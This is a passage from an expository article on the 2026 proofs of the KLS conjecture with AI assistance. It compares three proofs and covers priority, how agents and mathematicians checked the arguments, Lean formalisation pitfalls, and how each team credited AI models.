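The trick would have been much less useful if the cumulant bound had grown with the dimension. The number of copies goes to infinity as $a$ goes to zero or $\beta$ goes to infinity, and even a factor like $4^{\log^*}$ would go to infinity with it. Bizeul and colleagues can use so many dimensions because they had already proved a cumulant bound that doesn't depend on the dimension.

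### The third proof

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use no random process. They bound the Appell polynomials of every degree with a variational argument that maximises over the measure and the test function together. This argument replaces both the cumulant induction and the suspension, because it includes all test functions from the start.

Their explicit constant depends on some care with third moments. For $k=1,\dots,n$, let $S_k$ be the matrix with entries $\mathbb E[X_kX_iX_j]$. The July work gives $\sum_kS_k^2\le8I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. They also prove that

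$$\sum_{k=1}^n\mathrm{Tr}(TS_kTS_k)\le4\,\mathrm{Tr}(T^2)$$

for every symmetric matrix $T$. The first estimate deals with one index of an array at a time and the second with two. An array with $d$ indices has $d(d-1)/2$ pairs of them, so for large $d$ the pairs dominate, and a 4 there in place of an 8 makes a difference. The 4 can't be improved. For the product of exponentials, the only nonzero entry of $S_k$ is a 2 in position $(k,k)$, and with $T=I$ both sides equal $4n$.

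The bounds on Appell polynomials cover only repeated integration of constant arrays. The Poincaré inequality needs a bound on the integration of every admissible field, and the proof uses the operator comparison to get it. In one dimension every reasonable function has an antiderivative, but in the plane the field $(-y,x)$ circulates around the origin and isn't the gradient of any function. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call a field of symmetric arrays compatible if its curl is zero, which rules out such circulation, and they integrate only compatible fields.

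The difficulty is that the adjoint of differentiation, a weighted form of divergence, can turn a compatible field into one that circulates. The proof splits the adjoint's output into a compatible part and an orthogonal remainder, using a weighted version of the Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition from vector calculus, and bounds the remainder through its curl. The result compares the integration operators for arrays with different numbers of indices, and its coefficient doesn't get worse as the number of indices grows. This matters because a measure with less curvature needs a longer chain of integrations, which involves arrays with more indices. If the coefficient got worse, the bound would again depend on the curvature and, through it, on the dimension.

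Together with the Appell bounds, this comparison shows that the squared norm of the full integration operator is at most 24, so $C_P\le25$. This is the only October paper on the general case that gives an explicit value for the constant.

### Credit and priority

Going by submission time, Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec had the first complete proof. In their abstract, they call the criterion from version 1 of Song and Zhang's paper "the crucial step". They also cite the nearly constant bound and describe their own contribution as removing the remaining dependence on dimension. The cumulant induction and the suspension are their own work. Song and Zhang reached the same conclusion by another method in version 2 the same evening, apparently without knowing about the other paper.

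Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also state the bound from version 1, and describe other October work as concurrent with their own. Their superseded approach with Stein kernels also gave a nearly constant bound. This suggests that they had been working on the problem for some time, which fits their description. But the approach has no date, so it can't show whether they reached that bound before 1 October.

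Later papers mostly credit all three teams. Li and Zadik refer to three proofs and call Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's the third. *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* cites the three preprints together, with Song and Zhang first, and takes the value $1/25$ from the last. The opening paragraphs of Microsoft Research's announcement name the July bound as the best result before Song and Zhang's work and don't mention the other two teams. This accurately describes what Song and Zhang did between July and October, but someone who read only those paragraphs wouldn't learn that three specialists had submitted a complete proof slightly earlier.

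None of these papers disputes anyone's priority. It is probably fairest to say that Song and Zhang found the step that made a constant bound reachable, and that two teams then proved one on the same day. Calling the conjecture "proved by Song and Zhang" is reasonable if it isn't taken to mean that only they proved the constant bound.

### What the three days say about the agents

Song and Zhang uploaded the two versions of their paper 82 hours and 38 minutes apart. Their agents took that long to get from $4^{\log^*n}$ to a constant only if work on the constant bound began when version 1 went up and ended when version 2 did. Song and Zhang may have had the new argument half finished on 1 October and posted the weaker theorem because it was ready. They may equally have found the missing idea on the Saturday, in which case the agents' share took much less than 82 hours, because the interval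 also had to cover writing and checking.

If the other team, Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, first saw version 1 when the server released it on the Thursday evening, US time, they had about 67 hours to find their induction, work out the suspension and write the paper. They had help from ChatGPT and knew the subject as well as anyone, but they hadn't spent the previous weeks on Song and Zhang's approach. Their speed suggests that the last step was fairly accessible once the criterion was public, so the quick revision is weak evidence that there was anything special about Song and Zhang's agents.

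Finding the criterion was the harder part, and the upload times don't show how long it took. Measuring the agents' speed would require knowing when they were asked to remove the last factor and when they returned an argument that passed checking.

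## How was the proof checked, by agents and by mathematicians?

Song and Zhang's agents checked arguments during the search, when most candidate approaches were going to fail. After 1 October, mathematicians checked the finished text. Their work is public, and it is the main reason to be confident in the theorem. Little information about the agents' checks is public.

### What the agents checked

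Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии*, summarises Microsoft's announcement for the Russian technology site iXBT. According to this summary, several agents explored different directions in parallel, did large calculations (some with high-order tensors) and checked intermediate reasoning. Song and Zhang assessed the intermediate results, dropped the ideas that had failed and chose which ones to develop.

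The summary is second-hand and omits details needed to judge the checks, such as whether the reviewing agent ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the argument, whether it read whole proofs or single lemmas, and whether any checking used Lean. Running agents in parallel doesn't make them independent reviewers, because agents that explore different directions may never read each other's work.

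Darth Sahara credits Song and Zhang with the recursive method and with version 2's final estimate, which shows that the losses in successive rounds shrink fast enough for their total to stay bounded in every dimension. A reviewer who checks one round at a time can't see whether the total stays bounded. If this account is right, Song and Zhang themselves did the part that step-by-step checking is least able to cover.

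### Why a model can approve a wrong proof

A proof in ordinary mathematical language leaves most of its steps for the reader to fill in. A language model that has seen many similar arguments can fill them in fluently even when they don't hold in the case at hand. Current models still often fail to tell rigorous research-level proofs from flawed ones, although they do much better when told to keep cautious notes, as a mathematician would.

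Sign errors show why reading line by line isn't enough. The one-dimensional proof of the criterion uses the identity $F_{-Lu}(z)=z\,F_{u'}(z)$ for tilt averages. If someone wrote $-z$ in place of $z$, the proof would survive, because it uses only the squares of the coefficients. It also uses

$$\int (Lu)^2\,d\mu=\int (u'')^2\,d\mu+\int V''(u')^2\,d\mu .$$

A minus sign before the last term would break the argument, because the energies in the chain would no longer have to tend to zero. The two errors look equally small, so a reviewer has to know what the later steps use to tell which one matters.

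Testing the second identity on an example reveals the error. For the standard Gaussian and $u(x)=x$, we have $Lu=-x$, $u''=0$ and $V''=1$, so both sides equal 1. With the wrong sign, the right side would be $-1$, which is impossible because the left side is the mean of a square.

False alarms are a problem too. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and a reviewing agent catches a wrong step 90% of the time but also objects to 1% of the correct ones. It will raise about eleven objections, at most one of which will be right. Someone then has to check them all, and after finding ten mistaken objections may be tempted to dismiss the eleventh without checking it.

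An adversarial reviewer, whose task is to break the argument, helps most when it has to support an objection with something easy to check, such as a measure for which the lemma fails. A vague complaint that a step "needs more justification" takes the reader nearly as much work to check as the step itself. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, describes a similar arrangement in the Tau Ceti library. AI systems write the library's mathematics in Lean, people own the plans for its contents, and AI reviewers examine contributions adversarially against published criteria. Because Lean checks the logic, these reviewers can concentrate on other faults. In an informal search for a KLS proof, reviewers would also have to look for logical errors.

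### What the specialists rewrote

Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec's paper is 32 pages long, while version 2 of Song and Zhang's is 140. The three mathematicians worked through the proofs ChatGPT had found and improved the exposition. Klartag and Lehec had proved the slicing and thin-shell conjectures, so they knew where arguments of this kind tend to go wrong.

Bizeul and colleagues' account of the criterion includes details that a quick reading could easily miss. The proof needs a function that makes the Poincaré inequality an equality, and the exponential distribution has no such function. They therefore first add Gaussian noise of variance $\varepsilon$ to the measure and then multiply its density by $e^{-\delta|x|^2/2}$. This gives a smooth measure whose curvature lies between $\delta$ and $\delta+1/\varepsilon$ in every direction, and they show that such a function exists for it. The final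 bound still holds when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ go to zero.

The chain of functions needs similar care. Each step solves an equation $-Lu=g$, differentiates the solution and integrates by parts, which would leave an extra term at infinity if $u$ grew too quickly. Bizeul and colleagues prove that if $g$ and all its derivatives grow no faster than polynomials, then so do $u$ and all its derivatives. The next step can therefore start from the same assumptions as the previous one.

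They also prove the combinatorial lemma on arrays, which we can check by hand in its smallest case. Take an array $T_{ijk}$ that doesn't change when $j$ and $k$ trade places, and average it over both orders of its first two indices. The lemma claims that this can't shrink the array by more than a factor of 4. The obvious worry is that the average could be zero, which would happen if swapping the first two indices always changed the sign of $T$. But then

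$$T_{ijk}=-T_{jik}=-T_{jki},$$

so moving the first index to the end also changes the sign. Doing this three times brings back $T_{ijk}$ with a minus sign, so $T$ must have been zero from the start. The counting argument in Bizeul and colleagues in fact gives a factor of 2 in this case, and they round it up to 4 to get a simple formula for all sizes.

This rewriting covers the criterion but not the recursion that takes version 2 to a constant bound, because Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec replaced Song and Zhang's rounds with their own induction. If that recursion contained a mistake, the KLS conjecture would still be proved, because the shorter proof doesn't use it. An error in the criterion would have been more serious, since both papers of 4 October depend on it. Even then, the third proof would hold, because Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan get from polynomials to the Poincaré constant by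 comparing integration operators instead.

The three proofs aren't fully independent. All of them start from the July estimate for quadratic functions, for which Bizeul and Letwin had each written out a proof. All three teams also used AI, and models with the same weakness can make the same mistake in different papers, so it is important that specialists read the arguments as well as generate them.

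### The proof in another language

Li and Zadik approached the theorem from statistics in November. Suppose that a statistician sees only $Y=\sqrt t\,X+G$, where $X$ is drawn from a log-concave measure and $G$ is standard Gaussian noise, and wants to estimate $f(X)$. They show that $C_P(\mu)\le C$ holds exactly when every estimator has a mean squared error of at least

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{1+Ct}$$

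for every $t>0$ and every suitable $f$. When $X$ is itself standard Gaussian and $f(x)=x$, the best possible error is $1/(1+t)$, which agrees with $C=1$. With the constant 25 from the third proof and $t=1/25$, at least half the variance of $f(X)$ remains unexplained in every dimension, whatever $f$ is.

Li and Zadik then recast a slight variant of the third proof in these terms. They start with estimators that are polynomials in $Y$. They use a method by Sohn and Wein to show that no polynomial of a given degree does well, and build the certificates it needs from the solution of $-Lu=f$. The resulting bound doesn't get worse as the degree grows, so it also holds for general estimators.

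Li and Zadik take cumulant estimates from the earlier work and rework only the argument that leads from those estimates to the Poincaré constant. Translating that argument into another field is a demanding check on it, because a writer has to find out what each step uses before restating it. Li and Zadik say that AI models helped explain the existing proofs to them, and they take full responsibility for their paper's accuracy.

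They state that they haven't verified OpenAI's proof, published in October, of a related log-Sobolev conjecture that is stronger than the bound in their own paper. They describe the KLS conjecture as established and give no such warning about it.

No correction to the theorem has followed. Song and Zhang had posted neither a third version of their paper nor a withdrawal notice by 22 October. *A note on slicing* cited all three proofs in November, though its author may have accepted them without checking them.

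### The Lean formalisation

Darth Sahara also reports that a Lean 4 formalisation gave the result further support. The summary doesn't identify the formalisation's authors, the exact statement they proved or the proof they followed, all of which affect what the formalisation establishes.

A formalisation doesn't have to follow the original paper. Grigori Perelman posted a compressed proof of the Poincaré conjecture, fewer than 70 pages long, in 2002 and 2003, and John Morgan and Gang Tian expanded it into a book of more than 500 pages. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a Lean proof that mainly follows the book. Someone formalising KLS could likewise use one of the other two proofs instead of Song and Zhang's 140-page proof. Lean would confirm the theorem just as firmly, but this wouldn't check version 2 of Song and Zhang's paper.

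A human needs to read the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers when $n\ge3$. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so $a=b=c=0$ is a counterexample. The statement compiles, but no proof of it will, so anyone who tries to prove it should discover the mistake.

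A worse mistake is possible when stating the KLS conjecture in Lean. Suppose someone copies the definition of $1/\psi_\mu$ word for word, as the infimum of $\mu^+(\partial A)/\min\{\mu(A),1-\mu(A)\}$ over all sets $A$. Mathematicians leave out sets of mass zero without saying so. In Lean, dividing a real number by zero gives zero by convention, so the empty set has ratio $0/0=0$. No ratio is negative, so the infimum is 0, and $\psi_\mu=1/0$ is again 0. The conjecture then reads $0\le C$, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. A reader could notice the fault by trying the dumbbell, because this version of the bound holds even when the neck is thin enough that it should fail. This example is only an illustration, and there is no sign that the reported formalisation made this mistake. The order of the quantifiers also matters, because the conjecture needs one $C$ that works for every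 $n$, not a separate $C$ for each.

A formalisation can also assume large theorems from the literature. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people must still verify how it words such theorems and whether its statements match the original papers. A Lean proof of KLS that assumed the Song–Zhang criterion would still be useful, but it would not check the step that most needs checking.

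If the statement is right and the proof complete, a machine check can find errors that specialists have missed. The classification of finite simple groups took about a hundred mathematicians several decades. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the classification's main ingredients, and avoided it by taking a different route. The classification still held, but readers had relied on that argument for years.

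The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) stresses a more everyday benefit. No researcher can check every result they use, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A computer scientist who wants to use $C_P\le25$ to bound the running time of a sampling algorithm may not be able to judge an argument about Appell polynomials. With a Lean proof of that exact inequality, they would only have to understand the statement.

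### Two contrasting cases

On 6 October, two days after the first complete proofs of KLS, OpenAI released 722 papers containing 377 proofs. By 9 October, it had withdrawn three papers in algebraic geometry because of a misplaced minus sign, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena. These withdrawals don't give an error rate, since mathematicians had barely begun to read the other papers.

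Bad writing also made some papers hard to check. Mihalis Dafermos, a Princeton expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that several papers in his field were too vague for anyone to verify, so he couldn't point to a specific flaw in them. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as something like raw data for now.

OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 theorems, by Xena's count, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture of Lech in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but readers could easily assume that a paper with Lean code had been checked in Lean.

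Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec also relied on AI, but they worked through its arguments before posting them. They had about three days to do this. At that pace, they would need more than three years to work through 377 proofs, even if they were experts in every field involved.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's model Claude, is the opposite case. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that Alpöge published more than 17 million lines of Lean code. Within 24 hours, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had reproduced the check and run the exported proof through several kernels, the small programs that test each logical step. Using several kernels guards against a bug in any one of them, and Xena notes that Lean's own kernel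 had recently had such a bug.

Alpöge didn't release the version in ordinary mathematical language, which runs to more than 250,000 pages and is too hard to read. A machine check on that scale establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't give mathematicians an argument they can analyze and reuse. For KLS, they had such an argument within days, and by November Li and Zadik had recast part of the third proof in statistical terms.

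## How did other teams working on the conjecture use AI?

Five papers on the conjecture from July to November 2026 include a statement by their authors about what AI did. In one, a model supplied the central idea and a full sketch of the proof, while in another, models mostly helped carry out the authors' suggestions. The teams wrote these statements afterwards, and each decided for itself what counts as an idea, so their general descriptions are hard to compare and less informative than the specific steps they credit to AI.

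### Ideas that came from a model

The clearest case is the proof for unconditional measures, whose density stays the same when any coordinate changes sign. Mikulincer and Zadik first spent about three weeks with AI models on an approach from information theory. A model then proposed, without being asked, replacing several key steps with an argument based on Dunkl operators. After four more days of exchanges, which they call intensive but relatively high-level, they had a complete proof sketch that shared little with the first three weeks' work.

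Dunkl operators combine derivatives with reflections. Dunkl introduced them in 1989 to study spherical harmonics, and physicists use them for certain solvable quantum systems. Write $R_jf$ for the function $f$ with the sign of $x_j$ flipped. The usual operator in this subject has $1/C_P$ as its smallest positive eigenvalue, and the new one adds

$$\frac{f-R_jf}{4x_j^2}$$

for every coordinate $j$. Suppose $f$ is odd in coordinate $i$ and even in all the others. Then only one of these terms survives, $f/(2x_i^2)$, and it raises the energy by half the mean of $f^2/x_i^2$. This helps, because the goal is a lower bound on the energy.

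But for $f=x_i$ the extra term is $1/(2x_i)$, and the integral of its square is infinite near zero. Multiplying the density by $\sqrt{|x_j|}$ in every coordinate changes the operator by $-\frac{1}{2x_j}\partial_jf$ for each $j$. For $f=x_i$ these changes add up to $-1/(2x_i)$, which cancels the extra term. Far from the origin, $\sqrt{|x_j|}$ grows without limit and distorts the measure too much, so the final proof uses a factor that levels off at 1. Mikulincer and Zadik don't say who found that correction.

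ChatGPT's contribution to the July bound was smaller. Letwin had been experimenting with moment measures and had noticed that third derivatives of the moment map $\varphi$ give the third moments of $\mu$. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro then pointed out a special case of what became the key estimate. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $\varphi$, whose average is the identity. The general estimate is

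$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Tr}(THTH)\le 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(T^2)\qquad\text{for every symmetric matrix }T,$$

and the model's version had $T=I$.

The difference between the two shows up in the third moments. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan write out how the estimate for $T$ leads to their bound on $\sum_k\mathrm{Tr}(TS_kTS_k)$, where the matrices $S_k$ hold the third moments. With $T=I$, that bound limits only the sum of all their squares, to $4n$. If $T$ is the projection onto a unit vector $\theta$, it becomes

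$$\big|\mathbb E[\langle X,\theta\rangle^2X]\big|^2\le4$$

in every dimension. Letwin noticed that the proof for the identity matrix also worked for every symmetric matrix, and this extension removed the dimension. Chen and Klartag's thin-shell paper from the same month contains a similar estimate for the identity matrix, and Letwin doesn't say whether the model had drawn on it.

In the third October proof, AI proposed measuring repeated integration by the size of the Appell polynomials. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan had suggested controlling the integrations through a recursive sequence of coefficients, but had not settled on these coefficients. This choice turns a question about solutions of differential equations into one about finitely many moments, because the size of the Appell polynomial of degree $d$ depends only on moments up to order $2d$.

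Bizeul and colleagues give ChatGPT the most credit. They write that it found most of the proofs and mathematical ideas, and the only exception they name is suspension. The induction on cumulants is therefore probably ChatGPT's, although they don't list its contributions one by one.

### Ideas that came from the mathematicians

The team that wrote the shortest proof describes its role as mostly understanding and explaining, but it also supplied the idea of suspension, which made ChatGPT's induction useful for the whole conjecture. Without suspension, the cumulant bound would have covered only linear functions, for which the Poincaré inequality is trivial in the isotropic case.

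Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan report a different division of labour. They describe three exchanges with the models, and in each one the first suggestion was theirs:

- They proposed maximising over the measure and the test function together. AI helped to combine the two resulting conditions, to construct the auxiliary functions from quadratic and cubic polynomials, and to prove the bounds that follow.
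- They suggested splitting the weighted divergence into a part that is a gradient and a correction, which they took from earlier work by Balasubramanian. AI helped to develop an estimate whose coefficient stays the same however many indices the arrays have.
- They suggested the recursive coefficients, and AI proposed the Appell norms.

Some suggestions of this kind contribute more to the work than others. "Split the divergence" is a standard move in vector calculus, and the hard part was getting a coefficient that doesn't depend on the number of indices. Joint maximisation is more unusual, and without it the induction would still have a circular step.

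Li and Zadik began their work on estimation in July 2026 and found a new proof of the original 1995 bound without AI. Their conversations with AI models then led to a new proof of Lee and Vempala's bound and to applications to the log-Sobolev inequality. Li and Zadik say most of the core ideas up to that point were their own, except those behind one important lemma.

A later suggestion came from AI and improved Li and Zadik's bound on the log-Sobolev constant. They compare the real estimation problem with a simpler one. If $t$ is the strength of the signal and $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two problems are, their bound is of order $(1+\Delta)/t$, so they want $t$ as large as possible while $\Delta$ stays bounded. In their own comparison the observation was pure noise, and $\Delta$ was of order $nK^4t^2$ for a measure whose linear functions have Gaussian tails of width $K$. This allows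 $t$ up to order $K^{-2}n^{-1/2}$ and gives the bound $K^2n^{1/2}$, which Bizeul had already proved. The models suggested drawing $X$ from the distribution a statistician would infer after mistaking pure noise for a real observation. That lowers $\Delta$ to order $nK^6t^3$ and the bound to $K^2n^{1/3}$. Adding known concentration results improved it to $K^2n^{1/4}$.

For the KLS part of the same paper, Li and Zadik say that the link with polynomial estimators was mainly theirs.

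### Who worked out the proofs and who checked them

ChatGPT wrote all the regularity arguments in the appendix of Letwin's paper. These routine arguments show that it is enough to prove the theorem for smooth measures on bounded sets. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan cite a lemma from that appendix when they extend their own third-moment estimate to all isotropic log-concave measures, so their proof of the conjecture relies on an argument that ChatGPT wrote in July. Letwin doesn't say in the disclosure how the appendix was checked.

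Mikulincer and Zadik write that they found the model's sketch difficult to understand and went through it only because the result was important and the method seemed new. The sketch had emerged in four days, but going through the details took several more weeks. This work also made the proof simpler.

| Paper | Source of the central idea | Who worked out the proof | Model named | Human checking |
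|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Zhang | Unclear for the criterion; the authors for the recursion, by a second-hand account | Authors and agents; exact division unclear | None in the abstract or listing | Authors assessed intermediate results, by the same account |
| Letwin | ChatGPT for the special case, Letwin for the general one | Letwin for the extension, ChatGPT for the appendix | ChatGPT 5.6 Pro | None described |
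| Mikulincer and Zadik | A model | A model for the sketch, the authors for the final version | None | The whole sketch, over several weeks |
| Bizeul and colleagues | Song and Zhang's criterion; mostly ChatGPT for the rest, the authors for suspension | Mostly ChatGPT | ChatGPT, no version | Authors worked to understand the proofs |
| Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan | The authors for most of the plan, AI for the Appell norms | Authors and models together | None ("several AI models") | All arguments |
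| Li and Zadik, KLS part | Mainly the authors for the link with estimation | AI for the ideas behind a key proposition | Four GPT models and two Claude models | Authors revised all arguments |

Some of the variation may come from how people prefer to describe their work. One team may write that ChatGPT "found" an argument, and another that AI "helped develop" it. But some of the difference is probably real, because two papers that share an author, Zadik, describe very different contributions from AI. A model supplied the core ideas for the unconditional case, whereas the authors supplied most of the early ideas in the paper on estimation.

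The table also shows that the teams' work with AI would be hard to repeat, because only two of the six papers name exact models. Li and Zadik list GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but they don't say which model suggested what.

### Was the conjecture easy for AI?

Bizeul and colleagues open their paper by writing that, given the progress mathematicians had made on high-dimensional convex bodies in recent decades, the conjecture "poses little challenge for contemporary AI tools". So they are referring to the work that remained by the autumn of 2026, and they don't suggest that AI could have proved the conjecture from the literature of 1995.

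The third proof is the best evidence for the remark. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan don't use Song and Zhang's criterion, and they write that version 1 appeared while they were in the final stages of preparing their paper. Their project grew out of the July papers. If they had most of the proof by 1 October, a second team using AI models had come close to the full conjecture in under three months and without the first team's main idea. But they don't say how much they had by then. A footnote describes an earlier argument of theirs whose bound still grew with the dimension, and it isn't clear when they replaced it.

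The unconditional case also supports the remark, because Mikulincer and Zadik's project began weeks before version 1 came out. A model sketched the proof in only four days, using a route that experts apparently hadn't tried. But the proof relies on reflection symmetries that a general convex body doesn't have.

The proof by Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec is weaker evidence that the problem was easy than its speed suggests, because they started from version 1's criterion. *Convexity, the spectrum of free Laplacians and geometric consequences* likewise describes their cumulant bounds as what lets them apply that criterion. ChatGPT and three leading specialists got from the criterion to the theorem in three days, but this shows very little about how hard the criterion was to find. Song and Zhang had tried more than 100 approaches, which is a lot for an easy problem, even if many were small variations.

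People also did most of the groundwork. Letwin's estimate depends on Cordero-Erausquin and Klartag's theorem that moment maps exist, and the July 2026 bound depends on both Eldan's stochastic localization and Klartag's improved Lichnerowicz inequality. The remark allows for all this but leaves out that people kept steering the models after July. Mathematicians chose the problem, and they suggested most of the plan for the third proof. A model that can finish an argument after an expert points it in the right direction is extremely useful, but the conjecture could still be very difficult for the same model working alone.

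All three teams that published proofs in October started from the same July estimate and had access to the same new generation of models, so their results aren't independent evidence of what AI can do. Li and Zadik began their project in July and list models from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1, so the models were improving during the same months as the mathematics. The July estimate may have been what earlier attempts lacked, or the models may have become good enough at about the same time. We can't tell which from the published successes, and people whose models made no progress on KLS had little reason to write a paper about it.

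The remark is probably right about the step from the criterion to the theorem. It seems too strong for all the work from the July bound to the theorem, mainly because nobody outside Song and Zhang's project knows how the criterion was found.

### Single prompts and OpenAI's release

A direct test would give a model the July papers and a single prompt, with no internet access and no training data from October or later. A second run could add the statement of the Song–Zhang criterion without its proof. If the model succeeded only in the second run, finding the criterion would have been the hard part. Nobody appears to have published such a test for KLS, and it will get harder to run because newer models' training data will include the proofs.

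According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI's release of 6 October reported 372 results from an unreleased model, almost all of them from one agent and one prompt. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the typical effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. That is far less than the weeks of conversation behind the proof for unconditional measures.

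The model didn't solve every problem it was given. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so there was roughly one group of results for every eleven problems. It isn't clear whether KLS was among the 4,000.

The release probably didn't contain a proof of the general conjecture. Li and Zadik discuss one of its results, on a question very close to KLS, but they credit the proof of KLS only to the three October papers. OpenAI may have seen no reason to add another proof, because two complete ones were already public or about to be, so the lack of one wouldn't mean that its model had failed.

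In the release, OpenAI announced a proof of Bizeul's log-Sobolev conjecture, which bounds the log-Sobolev constant of a log-concave measure by a universal constant times $K^2$. With the usual normalisation, the Poincaré constant is at most the log-Sobolev constant. The announced result therefore implies a Poincaré bound that doesn't depend on the dimension for isotropic measures with bounded $K$, as the KLS conjecture predicts. This covers the isotropic cube, where $K=1$, but not the product of exponentials.

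OpenAI announced a stronger result on the log-Sobolev question than the bound of $K^2n^{1/4}$ that Li and Zadik reached with six public models, because OpenAI's bound doesn't grow with the dimension. If the proof holds and the model found it from a single prompt, as it did almost all the others, then one agent could solve a problem very close to KLS in October 2026. That would make the remark by Bizeul and colleagues more believable for OpenAI's unreleased model than for the public models that the KLS teams name.
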